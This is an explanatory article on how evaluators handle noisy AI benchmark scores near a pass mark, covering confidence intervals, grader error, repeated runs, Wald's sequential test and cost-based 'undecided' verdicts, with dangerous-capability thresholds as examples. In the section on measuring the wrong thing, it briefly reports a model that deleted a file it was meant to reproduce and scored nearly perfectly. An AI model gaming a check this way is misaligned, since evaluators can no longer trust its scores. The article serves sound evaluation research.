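# How evaluators classify noisy benchmark scores near a pass mark as AI models change

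## What is decided when a score lands near a pass mark?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks, called items, used to test AI models. An item might be a multiple-choice question about chemistry, or a real software bug with hidden checks that show whether the model's repair works. The model attempts every item, a grader marks each attempt right or wrong, and the share of right answers is the model's score. The grader is usually a program, and often a second language model. Automated grading can handle large numbers of results and treats different models consistently. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes it as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI capabilities.

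Many scores only appear in comparison tables, but when a score feeds a decision, somebody has to choose a pass mark, the number at which the verdict changes. For example, an AI developer may have promised tighter security once its models can do a certain kind of dangerous work, and it needs a number that triggers the promise. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) points out that test results go into high-stakes decisions that require clear-cut choices, such as whether to release a model. But scores have measurement error, and near the pass mark that error can easily be larger than the gap between the score and the pass mark.

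Suppose a developer gives three successive versions of a model a 100-item test with a pass mark of 80. Version A scores 76, version B 79 and version C 83. Going by the mark alone, A and B lack the capability being tested and C has it, even though B missed the mark by one item and C passed by only three.

### Score, true success rate and capability threshold

The phrase "version C passed" runs together three different things.

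The score of 83 describes how C did on 100 particular items on one occasion. The developer wants to know C's true success rate, which is the share C would get right over endless items of the same kind and endless runs. Nobody can observe this rate directly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes similarly between "benchmark accuracy", which concerns only the items in the test, and "generalized accuracy", which concerns the wider universe of similar items. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of that work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

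A simple equation connects the score to the true success rate:

$$\text{score} = \text{true success rate} + \text{error}$$

Specialists in human exams have worked with this equation since at least the 1960s. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied a version of it to language models. Miller treats test items as random draws from a much larger, unseen pool. The result on item $i$ is then $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the model's average result on that item and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of the particular attempt. Averaged over 100 items, the score can miss the true success rate because the draw included too many easy or hard items, because the attempts went unusually well or badly, or both. The error is zero on average, so the score is unbiased, but nobody knows the error's size or sign on any single test.

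The capability threshold is the level of ability that the pass mark stands for, and people define it in words. Michael Kane, writing about lawyers' licensing exams in The Bar Examiner (2002), calls this description the "performance standard" and the number the "passing score". For a bar exam, the performance standard describes what it means to be ready to practise law, and the passing score is a point on the exam's scale that is supposed to separate those who are ready from those who are not. Moving the passing score changes who passes without changing anybody's ability. Kane gives an example from medicine. In June 1998 the US National Institutes of Health lowered the body-mass index at which an adult counts as overweight, which reclassified 29 million Americans as overweight although their weight had not changed.

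People often use the word "threshold" for both capability thresholds and pass marks. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report published alongside the new model) uses it for a level of ability, that of a model that could take over all the work of a junior remote researcher at the company, and also for a score of 0.6 on a suite of research tasks. Only the first is a capability threshold in the sense used here, and the score of 0.6 is a pass mark.

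### How far the true success rate could be from the score

The usual measure of the error's typical size is the standard error. For a test with right-or-wrong items it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the score as a fraction and $n$ is the number of items. For version B this gives $\sqrt{0.79 \times 0.21 / 100} = 0.041$, or 4.1 points. B fell one point short of the mark, so the shortfall is about a quarter of the typical error.

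Miller recommends a 95% confidence interval that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. This relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that averages of many independent measurements follow a bell curve. The method works well with thousands of items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it with fewer. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 items for models whose true success rates they had set, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. At 100 items, the 95% intervals based on the CLT contained it only 92.5% of the time. That error is tolerable for a score of 79, but the method breaks down badly near the ends of the scale. A model that gets everything right has a standard error of zero, so its interval shrinks to a single point even though its true success rate is still uncertain.

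Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Bayesian intervals or an older method, the Wilson interval, which came much closer to 95% in their simulations. The Wilson interval includes every possible true success rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true rate rather than from the observed score. For a true rate of 80% on a 100-item test, the standard error is 4 points. A's score of 76 is one standard error below 80, B's 79 is a quarter of one below, and C's 83 is three-quarters of one above, so all three intervals include 80%.

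Nobody needs to check the rates one by one, because a formula gives both ends of the interval directly:

$$\frac{k + z^2/2 \;\pm\; z\sqrt{k(n-k)/n + z^2/4}}{n + z^2}$$

where $k$ is the number of items the model got right, $n$ is again the number of items in the test, and $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. For version B the part before the ± sign is 80.9, the part after it comes to 8.2, and dividing by 103.8 gives 0.700 and 0.858.

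| Version | Score | Standard error | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 4.3 points | 66.8 to 83.3 |
| B | 79 | 4.1 points | 70.0 to 85.8 |
| C | 83 | 3.8 points | 74.5 to 89.1 |

The intervals extend further below the score than above it because the formula shifts their centre slightly towards 50%. On this test, any score from 73 to 87 produces an interval that contains 80.

Wilson intervals now appear regularly in work on AI tests. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses them because its task sets are small and many of its rates are close to zero, where the simpler method performs worst.

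The "95%" describes how often the method's intervals would contain the true success rate over many repeated tests. If evaluators drew a fresh set of 100 items a thousand times, scored version B on each set and computed an interval each time, about 950 of those intervals would contain B's true success rate. The 95% does not mean that B's true success rate has a 95% chance of lying between 70.0 and 85.8, a mistake that Bowyer and colleagues note is common. To calculate that kind of probability, an evaluator has to add an assumption about which rates were plausible before the test.

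Given the intervals, each of the three scores is compatible with a true success rate on either side of the mark, which is why some evaluators allow a third verdict, "undecided". The table doesn't show that all three versions have a true success rate of 80%, since B's interval also contains 72% and 84%.

### False passes and false fails

A yes-or-no verdict can be a false pass, which credits a model with a capability it lacks, or a false fail, which misses a capability it has. To estimate how likely each error is, suppose that the pass mark is well chosen, so that a model exactly at the capability threshold would have a true success rate of 80%. The chance of scoring 80 or more on 100 freshly drawn items, with one attempt at each, is then as follows.

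| True success rate | Chance of scoring 80 or more |
|---|---|
| 70% | 2% |
| 75% | 15% |
| 78% | 37% |
| 80% | 56% |
| 82% | 75% |
| 85% | 93% |
| 90% | over 99% |

By assumption, a model with a true success rate of 78% lacks the capability, but it still reaches the pass mark a bit more than one time in three. A model at 82% has the capability but falls short one time in four. (A model at 80% has a better than even chance of passing because a score of exactly 80 counts as a pass.) For models at 70% or 90%, the verdict is almost always right.

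Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, describe the same two errors for school exams and explain that moving the mark reduces one only by increasing the other. If the developer lowers the mark from 80 to 75, the 82% model's risk of a false fail drops from 25% to about 3%, but the 78% model's risk of a false pass rises from 37% to about 80%. A longer test can reduce both risks.

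Which error is worse depends on what the test is for. Zieky and Perie give the example of airline pilots, where passing somebody who deserves to fail does more harm than failing somebody who deserves to pass. In a test for dangerous capabilities, where a pass means the model has the capability, a false fail tends to be worse because a dangerous model may be released with too little protection. A false pass also does harm. Gekker and colleagues mention needless limits on development and deployment, and a loss of trust in the test by the time a real danger appears. A developer that fears a false fail more can deliberately set the mark low. Anthropic did this with its mark of 0.6, which it calls conservative. It treats a score below the mark as ruling the capability out, and a score above it as a reason to look more closely.

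### Why some version is nearly always close

A series of AI models that improves has to cross the pass mark at some point, so evaluators can't count on close calls being rare enough to deal with by hand. When people sit an exam, most candidates may well land far from the mark. In the invented example, the versions improve by three or four points at a time, and the scores compatible with 80 run from 73 to 87, so about four versions in a row fall inside that range. If three of them had a true success rate of 78% and each faced fresh items, the chance that at least one would pass is about three in four.

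Anthropic's published results look much like this. One of its tests uses a hard subset of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. To pass, a model must solve more than half the problems on average over ten runs. In May 2025 Anthropic reported 15.4 of 42 problems for Claude Sonnet 4 (37%) and 16.6 for Claude Opus 4 (40%). By November the subset had 45 problems, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21 of them (47%). In February 2026 Anthropic reported an average of 21.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, less than one problem below the mark of 22.5.

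Bigger improvements don't guarantee a clear result either. On the research suite with the 0.6 pass mark, the two models of May 2025 scored 0.355 and 0.365. Six months later, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, only 0.004 above the mark.

### A precise measurement of the wrong thing

We have assumed so far that the pass mark accurately represents the capability threshold, and more testing cannot establish that it does. Police and fire departments in the United States used to set minimum heights and weights for recruits because they thought the work took strength. Although two people measuring height with a tape will agree to within a centimetre, Kane recounts that courts threw out many of these rules because employers had not shown that height and weight had much to do with doing the job.

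AI tests can go wrong in the same way. Gekker and colleagues note that a model earns the same point on a multiple-choice question whether it understands the question, eliminates the wrong options or guesses. They also describe a model that had to produce output identical to the contents of a file. It deleted the file, output nothing, and got a nearly perfect score. A confidence interval would not have caught this, because it only estimates how the model would do on more items of the same kind with the same grader. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests language models against Australian clinical policy, acknowledges this limitation in its Wilson intervals, which treat the items as draws from the rules its author would write, not from clinical practice.

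Kane considers an unclear performance standard a more basic problem than an imprecise passing score. If the standard is clearly described, people can tolerate some uncertainty about the number, but if the description is vague, they have no real basis for choosing one. Anthropic's threshold of automating a junior researcher is fairly concrete, but it is hard to connect to the tests. The company acknowledges that its automated tasks resemble short pieces of a junior researcher's day, whereas the full role involves complex work over much longer periods. Running a thousand more short tasks would give a more precise estimate of Claude's true success rate on such tasks without showing whether it could do the job.

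## How far can a score move when the capability has not changed?

Version B's standard error of 4.1 points is probably too small. The formula assumes that the 100 items are independent and that the grader makes no mistakes, and the result applies only to the exact wording the developer used. Real tests often don't meet these conditions. Most current work on error bars for language models builds on Miller, who found that the usual calculation understated the error by a factor of three on one widely used reading test.

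### Which items, and which attempts

A model doesn't have the same chance on every item. Write $p_i$ for its chance on item $i$, meaning the share of endless attempts at that item that it would get right. If the test draws $n$ items at random from a large pool and the model attempts each one $K$ times, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

$$\frac{\text{Var}(p_i) + \mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]/K}{n}$$

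$\text{Var}(p_i)$ measures how much the model's chance of success varies between items, and so how much its score depends on which items are in the test. $\mathbb{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]$ is the variance due to chance in a single attempt, averaged over items. An item that the model always or never solves adds nothing to this average, and one it solves half the time adds the most. Adding items reduces the contribution of both terms to the score's variance, while repeating runs on the same items reduces only that of the second.

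With a single run, the two parts always add up to $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the true success rate. For a rate of 80% that is 0.16, which gives a standard error of 4.0 points on 100 items however the sum divides. The division only matters once the evaluator starts rerunning the test. Here are three models that all have a true success rate of 80%:

| Model's chances on the items | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs | Endless runs |
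|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every item | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Certain on 60% of items, a coin flip on 40% | 4.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Certain on 80% of items, hopeless on 20% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

For the model with the coin flips, five runs bring the error down to 2.8 points. A single run on 200 items would give the same error with 200 attempts instead of 500. For a given number of attempts, new items reduce the error at least as much as repeated runs, but someone has to write them. Miller considers a case where the model's chances of answering each item correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one run, two runs cut the variance by a third and four runs by half, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds.

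Treating ten runs of 100 items as 1,000 independent attempts overstates how much reruns reduce the error. This gives an error of 1.3 points for all three models, half the correct figure for the model with the coin flips. *evalci* (2026), a software library that implements Miller's methods, avoids this mistake by grouping repeated attempts at the same item.

It is hard to tell which kind of model one has, because luck can make items look unequal when they are not. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of getting each item right and runs the test twice. Most items will score 100%, some 50% and a few zero, giving a variance between items of 0.08 when the true variance is zero. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) corrects for this by estimating the variance due to luck from the differences between runs and subtracting it. When Wang compared pairs of models on a set of maths problems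 with five runs each, the uncorrected estimates were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 items.

Miller advises against trying to remove the luck by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. On a true/false test, for example, the model's chances of answering correctly might be spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance above one half becomes a certain success and every chance below it a certain failure. This removes the luck but triples $\text{Var}(p_i)$ from 1/12 to 1/4, so the error of a single run stays the same and reruns can no longer reduce it. Wang observed much the same thing on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Luck contributed more of the error than the choice of items did at a temperature of 0.8, and less at 0.2, but the total was about the same. Lowering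 the temperature can also change the score itself. If the chances are spread evenly between one-third and 1, the model's true success rate rises from 67% to 75% at temperature zero.

### How much identical runs differ

Even at temperature zero, repeated runs are not identical in practice. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent) and two temperatures. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times. The gap between the best and worst runs of the same combination was between 2.2 and 6.0 points. One model at temperature zero scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. Tiny numerical differences in the hardware can change a word, often within the first few percent of the text, and the agent then takes different steps.

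One of their combinations averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. The full standard error for that score on 500 items is 2.1 points, so random variation between runs accounts for about half of the variance and the choice of items for the other half. If a 100-item test behaved the same way, repeated runs would have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, slightly more than the gap between versions A and B.

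More recent agents' scores also vary between runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents can speed up whole programs, ran eight agents three times each. The standard deviations of their scores ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points, though three runs give only a rough estimate. The top agent scored 34.6, 32.7 and 40.2.

Results vary much more on single items than in the total, because gains and losses on different items largely cancel. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a mid-range coding model five times on 32 test points. The model's overall score had a standard deviation of less than one point out of 100, yet it got 16 of the 32 test points right in some runs and wrong in others. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) had ten models look for 95 known security flaws in four identical passes. Of the flaws a model found at all, it found 62% in only some passes.

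Halving the error from luck also takes four times as many reruns. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the SWE-bench experiment implied that it would take about 9 runs to detect a gain of 2 points and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. Because every rerun uses the same items, the spread between runs measures only luck. A developer who runs version B ten times and sees scores from 76 to 82 can't tell from that range how B would have done on a different 100 items.

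### Related items

Many tests use groups of related questions. A reading test may ask several questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may translate one problem into many languages. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong, so each additional question about that passage adds less information than an unrelated question would.

If all groups have $m$ items, and the results of any two items in the same group have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

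$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Suppose the 100 items in the running example come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3. The factor is $1 + 4 \times 0.3 = 2.2$, and the standard error at a true success rate of 80% rises from 4.0 to 5.9 points. The test is about as informative as one with 45 unrelated items. Any score from 69 to 91 is now compatible with a true success rate of 80%, compared with 73 to 87 before.

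Real groups aren't so regular, so Miller's formula for clustered standard errors works directly from the results. It takes each pair of items in the same group, multiplies their deviations from the average score, and adds the sum of these products to the ordinary variance. Miller applied it to Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | Items per group, on average | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error |
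|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 16 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (maths problems in ten languages) | 10 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The correction raises the error on RACE-H only from 0.46 to 0.51 points, but it triples the error on DROP. Miller concluded that the confidence intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models were probably too narrow on reading tests for this reason. The MGSM figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem in different languages, close to the 0.3 assumed above.

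All of this requires knowing which items belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray infer unrecorded groups from how similar the items' texts are. This made their performance estimates 4% to 73% more accurate on tests of resistance to adversarial prompts.

### More variation than coin flips allow

So far, we have treated repeated attempts at an item as independent, each with the same chance $p$ of success. The number of successes in $K$ attempts then follows the binomial distribution, which has variance $Kp(1-p)$. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that repeated evaluations often vary more than this, especially tests of agents. This extra variation is called overdispersion. One possible cause is that $p$ itself changes. If a website that the agent needs is slow one afternoon, every attempt that afternoon has a lower chance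 of success.

The beta-binomial model allows for a changing coin. It first draws the chance from a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and then flips a coin with that chance $K$ times. A concentration parameter $\kappa$ sets how tightly the chances cluster around their average $p$, and the variance becomes

$$Kp(1-p)\left[1 + \frac{K-1}{\kappa+1}\right]$$

When $\kappa$ is very large, the bracket is close to 1 and the model reduces to the binomial. With $\kappa = 9$ and ten attempts, the bracket is 1.9. For an average chance of 80%, this raises the standard deviation from 1.3 to 1.7 successes out of ten. The formula is the same as the one for related items, with $1/(\kappa+1)$ as the correlation between attempts.

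Buran and Čadek added the parameter to a Rasch model, in which an agent's chance on a task depends only on the agent's ability and the task's difficulty. The extended model fitted results from AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, and Toolathlon, a test of agents, much better than the binomial version did. The ranking of agents barely changed (the rank correlation was at least 0.995), but the standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty. That underestimate is a problem for anyone using a pass mark, because a stable ranking doesn't help to determine whether a model is above or below a fixed score.

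More runs may not fix this. In a Rasch model, an agent that is unusually good at one particular task also looks overdispersed, because its overall ability and the task's difficulty alone can't explain its results there. Runs on different days would average out the effect of a slow website, but not an unusual strength on items that happened to be in the test.

The Beta distribution can also describe how a model's chance of success varies from item to item. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses it to predict results over many attempts from only a few, such as the chance that a model succeeds on all 60 of 60 attempts. With the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and five attempts at each, the paper's 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide, because 30 problems give little information about the wider pool.

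### Wording and practice examples

A person who can solve a problem can usually solve a rephrased version of it, but language models do this less reliably. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, propose adding terms to the equation for a score, so that a model's result on an item equals its true score on that item, plus separate shifts from the wording, settings and context, plus random error.

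Jo and Wilson measured how much wording shifts scores, using seven open models on eight tasks, such as picking a rhyming word or spotting sarcasm. Each question came in 20 phrasings, and the models answered at a temperature of 0.9. A model's score on the original wording differed from its average over the rephrasings by up to 15 points in either direction. On the rhyming task, the original wording lowered one model's score and raised the scores of two others. On single items, the score for a typical phrasing was 10 to 50 points away from the item's average. These were weak models, with at most 7 billion parameters, but in what Jo and Wilson call an initial probe, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini also shifted by up to about 8 points on a film recommendation task and somewhat more on graduate-level science questions.

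The examples that a prompt includes can matter as much as its wording. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision—language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked 19 models to say whether each of 198 portraits was a real photograph or AI-made. Before judging, each model saw four practice images with the right answers. The researchers repeated the test five times per model at temperature zero with the same instructions, changing the practice images each time. Scores ranged from 72.3% to 89.0% for gpt-5.5 and from 64.0% to 82.2% for gpt-5.4. With a pass mark of 80%, either model could have passed or failed depending on which practice images it saw.

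The practice images don't deserve all the blame. Each redraw also changed the 198 portraits slightly, so the ranges are an upper limit on the effect of the examples. The researchers also reran four models with an identical prompt to see how often answers changed anyway. For claude-sonnet-4.6, new practice images changed 6.8% of answers and an identical prompt 1.5%. For gpt-5.5 the figures were 11.4% and 9.1%, so most of its changes would have happened with the same pictures. (The identical rerun came 15 days later, and changes on the provider's side may have contributed.)

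If 9% of answers changed independently, the score would move by only about two points between passes. The 17-point range suggests that many answers changed in the same direction, as would happen if the model became generally more likely to answer "AI". By contrast, gemma-4-31b changed its answer at least once on 29% of the portraits, but its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.9 points.

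Wording effects mostly cancel if they vary randomly from item to item. If each item's wording randomly raised or lowered the chance of a correct answer by 10 points, the average over 100 items would be off by about one point. But the same people usually write all the items in the same style, and a single set of instructions or practice images often applies to the whole test. Any shift that all the items share is a bias, and making the test longer does not reduce it.

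Averaging over many phrasings helps but doesn't remove the bias. Jo and Wilson show that the average approaches the true score plus any shift the rephrasings share. That shift is hard to check because nobody knows the full range of natural phrasings. Their method improves on the original wording only if the rephrasings are closer to that range. It also takes many more attempts, though statistical models can reduce the number. Tironi and colleagues treat prompts as if they were test items and fit their Beta model to a small sample of graded answers. With 300 answers on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, their estimate of the spread of scores over prompts was off by 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for a similar method.

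### Errors in grading

A grader that makes mistakes changes what the pass mark means. Suppose a language model acts as the judge. It accepts 95% of right answers (its true-positive rate) and also 10% of wrong ones (its false-positive rate). A model with a true success rate of 80% will then appear to have a rate of

$$0.95 \times 0.80 + 0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.78$$

With this judge, a model needs a true success rate of 82.4% to score 80%, which in effect raises the pass mark. But below a true rate of about 67%, the same judge scores models too high, so a model with a true rate of 30% scores 35.5%. Wrong answer keys, which come up again with AusClinBench, can distort scores in a similar way even when the grader is a simple program.

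The judge's two-point bias matters more on a larger test. On 100 items, it lowers the chance that a model at exactly 80% reaches the mark from 56% to 37%. On 10,000 items, the model would score 78%, give or take 0.8 points, and would almost certainly fail. Adding items shrinks the random error but not the bias, so the narrow confidence interval makes the score look more accurate than it is.

If the evaluator knows the judge's two rates, the remedy is to move the mark to 78. Usually the evaluator has to estimate them by having people grade a sample of the same answers, and those estimates have errors of their own. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test that takes this into account. They count failures instead of successes, so a "positive" in their paper is an answer that the judge flags as wrong. The judge above flags 90% of wrong answers (TPR) and 5% of right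 ones (FPR). If $\alpha$ is the highest failure rate that the evaluator will tolerate, the corresponding rate of flagged answers is

$$\alpha' = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,\alpha$$

For a tolerance of 20% this gives 22%, which is the mark of 78 again. The test then certifies the model only if the share of flagged answers is below

$$\alpha' - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n_J} + \frac{\alpha^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1} + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}$$

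where $n_J$ is the number of answers that only the judge has graded, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of wrong and right answers in the sample that people graded. The factor 1.645 keeps the risk of certifying a model that fails too often at about 5%. The first term under the root is the ordinary sampling error, and the other two allow for the uncertainty about the judge.

Suppose people grade 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and the judge grades another 10,000. The model passes if the judge flags at most 18.0% of its answers, which means a judge's score of at least 82.0%. If the evaluator knew the judge's rates exactly, 78.7% would be enough. Feng and colleagues call the resulting loss of power the "oracle gap". A model needs a true success rate of about 84.6% to have an even chance of certification, compared with 80.8% if the judge's rates were known. Nearly all of the extra margin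 comes from the 100 human grades, so another 10,000 grades from the judge would hardly narrow it.

The judge is still worth using here, since a test with only the 100 human grades would require about 86.6%. But Feng and colleagues prove that a judge beats human grades alone only if its two rates are far enough apart, and in their experiments on toxic comments and unsafe replies, the weaker judges often made the test worse. A rival method, prediction-powered inference, uses the judge's grades to make the human estimate more precise without modelling the judge's errors. It usually detected acceptable models more often than the method that models those errors, but modelling them shows the evaluator what is wrong with the judge.

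The 5% guarantee is approximate, and it weakens when the human sample contains very few wrong answers. It also depends on the judge making errors at the same rates in both sets of answers, which may stop being true when a new version of the model writes differently.

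## When should the verdict be "undecided"?

With errors of this size, an evaluator who has to answer "present" or "absent" for versions A, B and C will often be wrong. A third verdict, "undecided", avoids some of those mistakes, but only if somebody specifies exactly when it applies. Otherwise evaluators will tend to use it whenever a clear verdict would be inconvenient. Statisticians have several precise rules for this, which can give different verdicts for the same score. One uses the confidence interval, another uses a running tally of the evidence, and another considers how serious each possible mistake would be.

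### Waiting for the interval to clear the mark

Under the interval rule, the verdict is "present" if the whole confidence interval lies above the pass mark, "absent" if the whole interval lies below it, and "undecided" if the interval contains the mark. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes this rule, using Wilson intervals, for checking whether an AI agent still works after a change. In one of the paper's examples, an agent succeeds in 90% of its trials and the pass mark is 85%. After 50 trials the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is undecided. With the same observed success rate, the verdict is still undecided after 100 trials, but after 200 the lower end is just above 85% and the agent passes.

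On the 100-item test, all three versions are undecided, because a model needs at least 88 for "present" and at most 72 for "absent". Outright mistakes become rare, but so do verdicts:

| True success rate | "Absent" | "Undecided" | "Present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 30% | under 1% |
| 75% | 28% | 72% | under 1% |
| 80% | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| 85% | under 1% | 75% | 25% |
| 90% | under 1% | 20% | 80% |

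A longer test produces more verdicts, and it is easy to estimate how much longer it has to be. A score that stays the same as the test grows will clear the mark after about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times m(1-m)}{(\hat p - m)^2}$$

items, where $m$ is the pass mark and $\hat p$ the score, both as fractions. Version A would need about 385 items and version C about 680. Version B, one point below the mark, would need more than 6,100. For a model as close as B, "undecided" is in practice often the final answer, because nobody is going to write that many items.

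Some researchers use only half of the rule. In *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models*, Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) studied which abilities a small model kept after heavy compression. They credited it with an ability only if its score beat both guessing and always giving the most common answer by two standard errors. The model's 53.7% on WinoGrande, which has two options per question, was too low to qualify. This approach groups abilities the model lacks with abilities for which the evidence is thin. That seems fine for researchers who want to avoid overclaiming, but it would be a bad habit in a test for dangerous capabilities, where people could easily take "not demonstrated" to mean "absent".

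### Wald's sequential test

The interval rule takes the number of items as given. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a method that lets the results determine when to stop. *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945) describes collecting cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose, with the investigator deciding which risks of error are acceptable. The method was first used in quality control. Educational testers have applied it to students since 1969, according to *The Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Educational Testing* (Eggen, 2008).

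The evaluator first picks two success rates, one on each side of the mark, such as 75% and 85%. The range between them is the indifference zone. Eggen gives two reasons for having one. The first is that nobody can guarantee the right decision about a student very close to the mark. The second is that an examiner may not much care how such a student is classified, which is a value judgment and doesn't necessarily apply to AI. If a model at 79% is harmless and one at 81% is dangerous, the evaluator shouldn't be indifferent between them.

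The evaluator then compares how likely the results are under each rate. A right answer is more likely from an 85% model than from a 75% model, so it adds $\ln(0.85/0.75) = 0.125$ to the tally. A wrong answer adds $\ln(0.15/0.25) = -0.511$. It takes about four right answers to offset one wrong one, so the tally stays roughly level when the success rate is near 80%.

Testing stops when the tally reaches one of two bounds. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable risk of calling a 75% model "present" and $\beta$ the acceptable risk of calling an 85% model "absent", the bounds are

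$$\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha} \quad\text{and}\quad \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With both risks at 5%, these are $\ln 19 = 2.94$ and $-2.94$. After 100 items, the three versions stand as follows:

| Version | From right answers | From wrong answers | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +9.51 | −12.26 | −2.75 |
| B | +9.89 | −10.73 | −0.84 |
| C | +10.39 | −8.68 | +1.70 |

None has reached a bound, so testing continues for all three. One more wrong answer would settle A as "absent", while C would need ten right answers in a row to count as "present". (An evaluator who had checked the tally after every item might have stopped earlier, depending on the order of the results.)

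Equivalently, testing continues as long as the number of right answers is within 4.6 of 80.3% of the items so far. At 100 items, scores from 76 to 84 are undecided, compared with 73 to 87 under the interval rule. Wald's test reaches more verdicts partly because it allows a 5% risk of error on each side, where the 95% interval allows 2.5%, but mainly because it doesn't limit that risk when the true success rate is inside the indifference zone. A model with a true success rate of exactly 80% will eventually get a verdict, and that verdict will be "present" a little less than half the time.

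Wald's formulas give an average of about 89 items for a model at 85%, 78 for one at 75%, and 136 for one midway between the two. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 170. No other test with these error rates needs fewer items on average at the two chosen rates. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (2025) gives a new derivation of this classic result. Bhardwaj reports that the method reduced the number of trials by 78% in experiments with AI agents, but the reduction is smallest for models near the mark, the ones that matter here.

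Stricter error rates require more items. Lowering both risks from 5% to 1% moves the bounds out to 4.60 and raises the average for the 85% model from 89 items to about 151. The average number of items grows with the logarithm of $1/\alpha$. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) proves a lower bound with the same logarithmic growth for a family of tests that decide whether to accept a new version.

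The width of the zone also strongly affects the length of the test. Eggen simulated 5,000 students taking a maths test of at most 25 items, which the computer chose to suit each student. Doubling the width of the zone cut the average length from 23.2 items to 11.4, while the share of correct decisions fell from 95.8% to 95.2%. With a version of the interval rule, the test averaged 15.4 items and 94.6% of decisions were correct. I would not expect AI evaluators to shorten their tests this much with so little loss of accuracy, because most of the simulated students were well away from the pass mark, and successive versions of a model often score close to it.

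### Weighing the costs

Wald's test needs error rates, and the usual choice of 5% is mostly a convention. It is possible to start instead from what each mistake would cost. Let $P$ be the probability that the capability is present given the score, which the evaluator can get from a statistical model of the kind described in the next section. Missing the capability costs $M$, a false alarm costs $F$, and withholding judgment costs $d$. The expected costs are then $P \times M$ for saying "absent", $(1-P) \times F$ for saying "present", and $d$ for "undecided". Choosing the cheapest gives

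- "absent" if $P < d/M$
- "present" if $P > 1 - d/F$
- "undecided" otherwise.

Suppose a miss costs 10, a false alarm 2 and waiting 1. The verdict is "absent" below 10%, "present" above 50%, and "undecided" in between:

| $P$ | Cost of "absent" | Cost of "present" | Cost of "undecided" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 1 | absent |
| 15% | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1 | undecided |
| 40% | 4.0 | 1.2 | 1 | undecided |
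| 60% | 6.0 | 0.8 | 1 | present |

The undecided zone is lopsided because a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. The evaluator has to be at least 90% sure before saying "absent", but only slightly more than 50% sure before saying "present".

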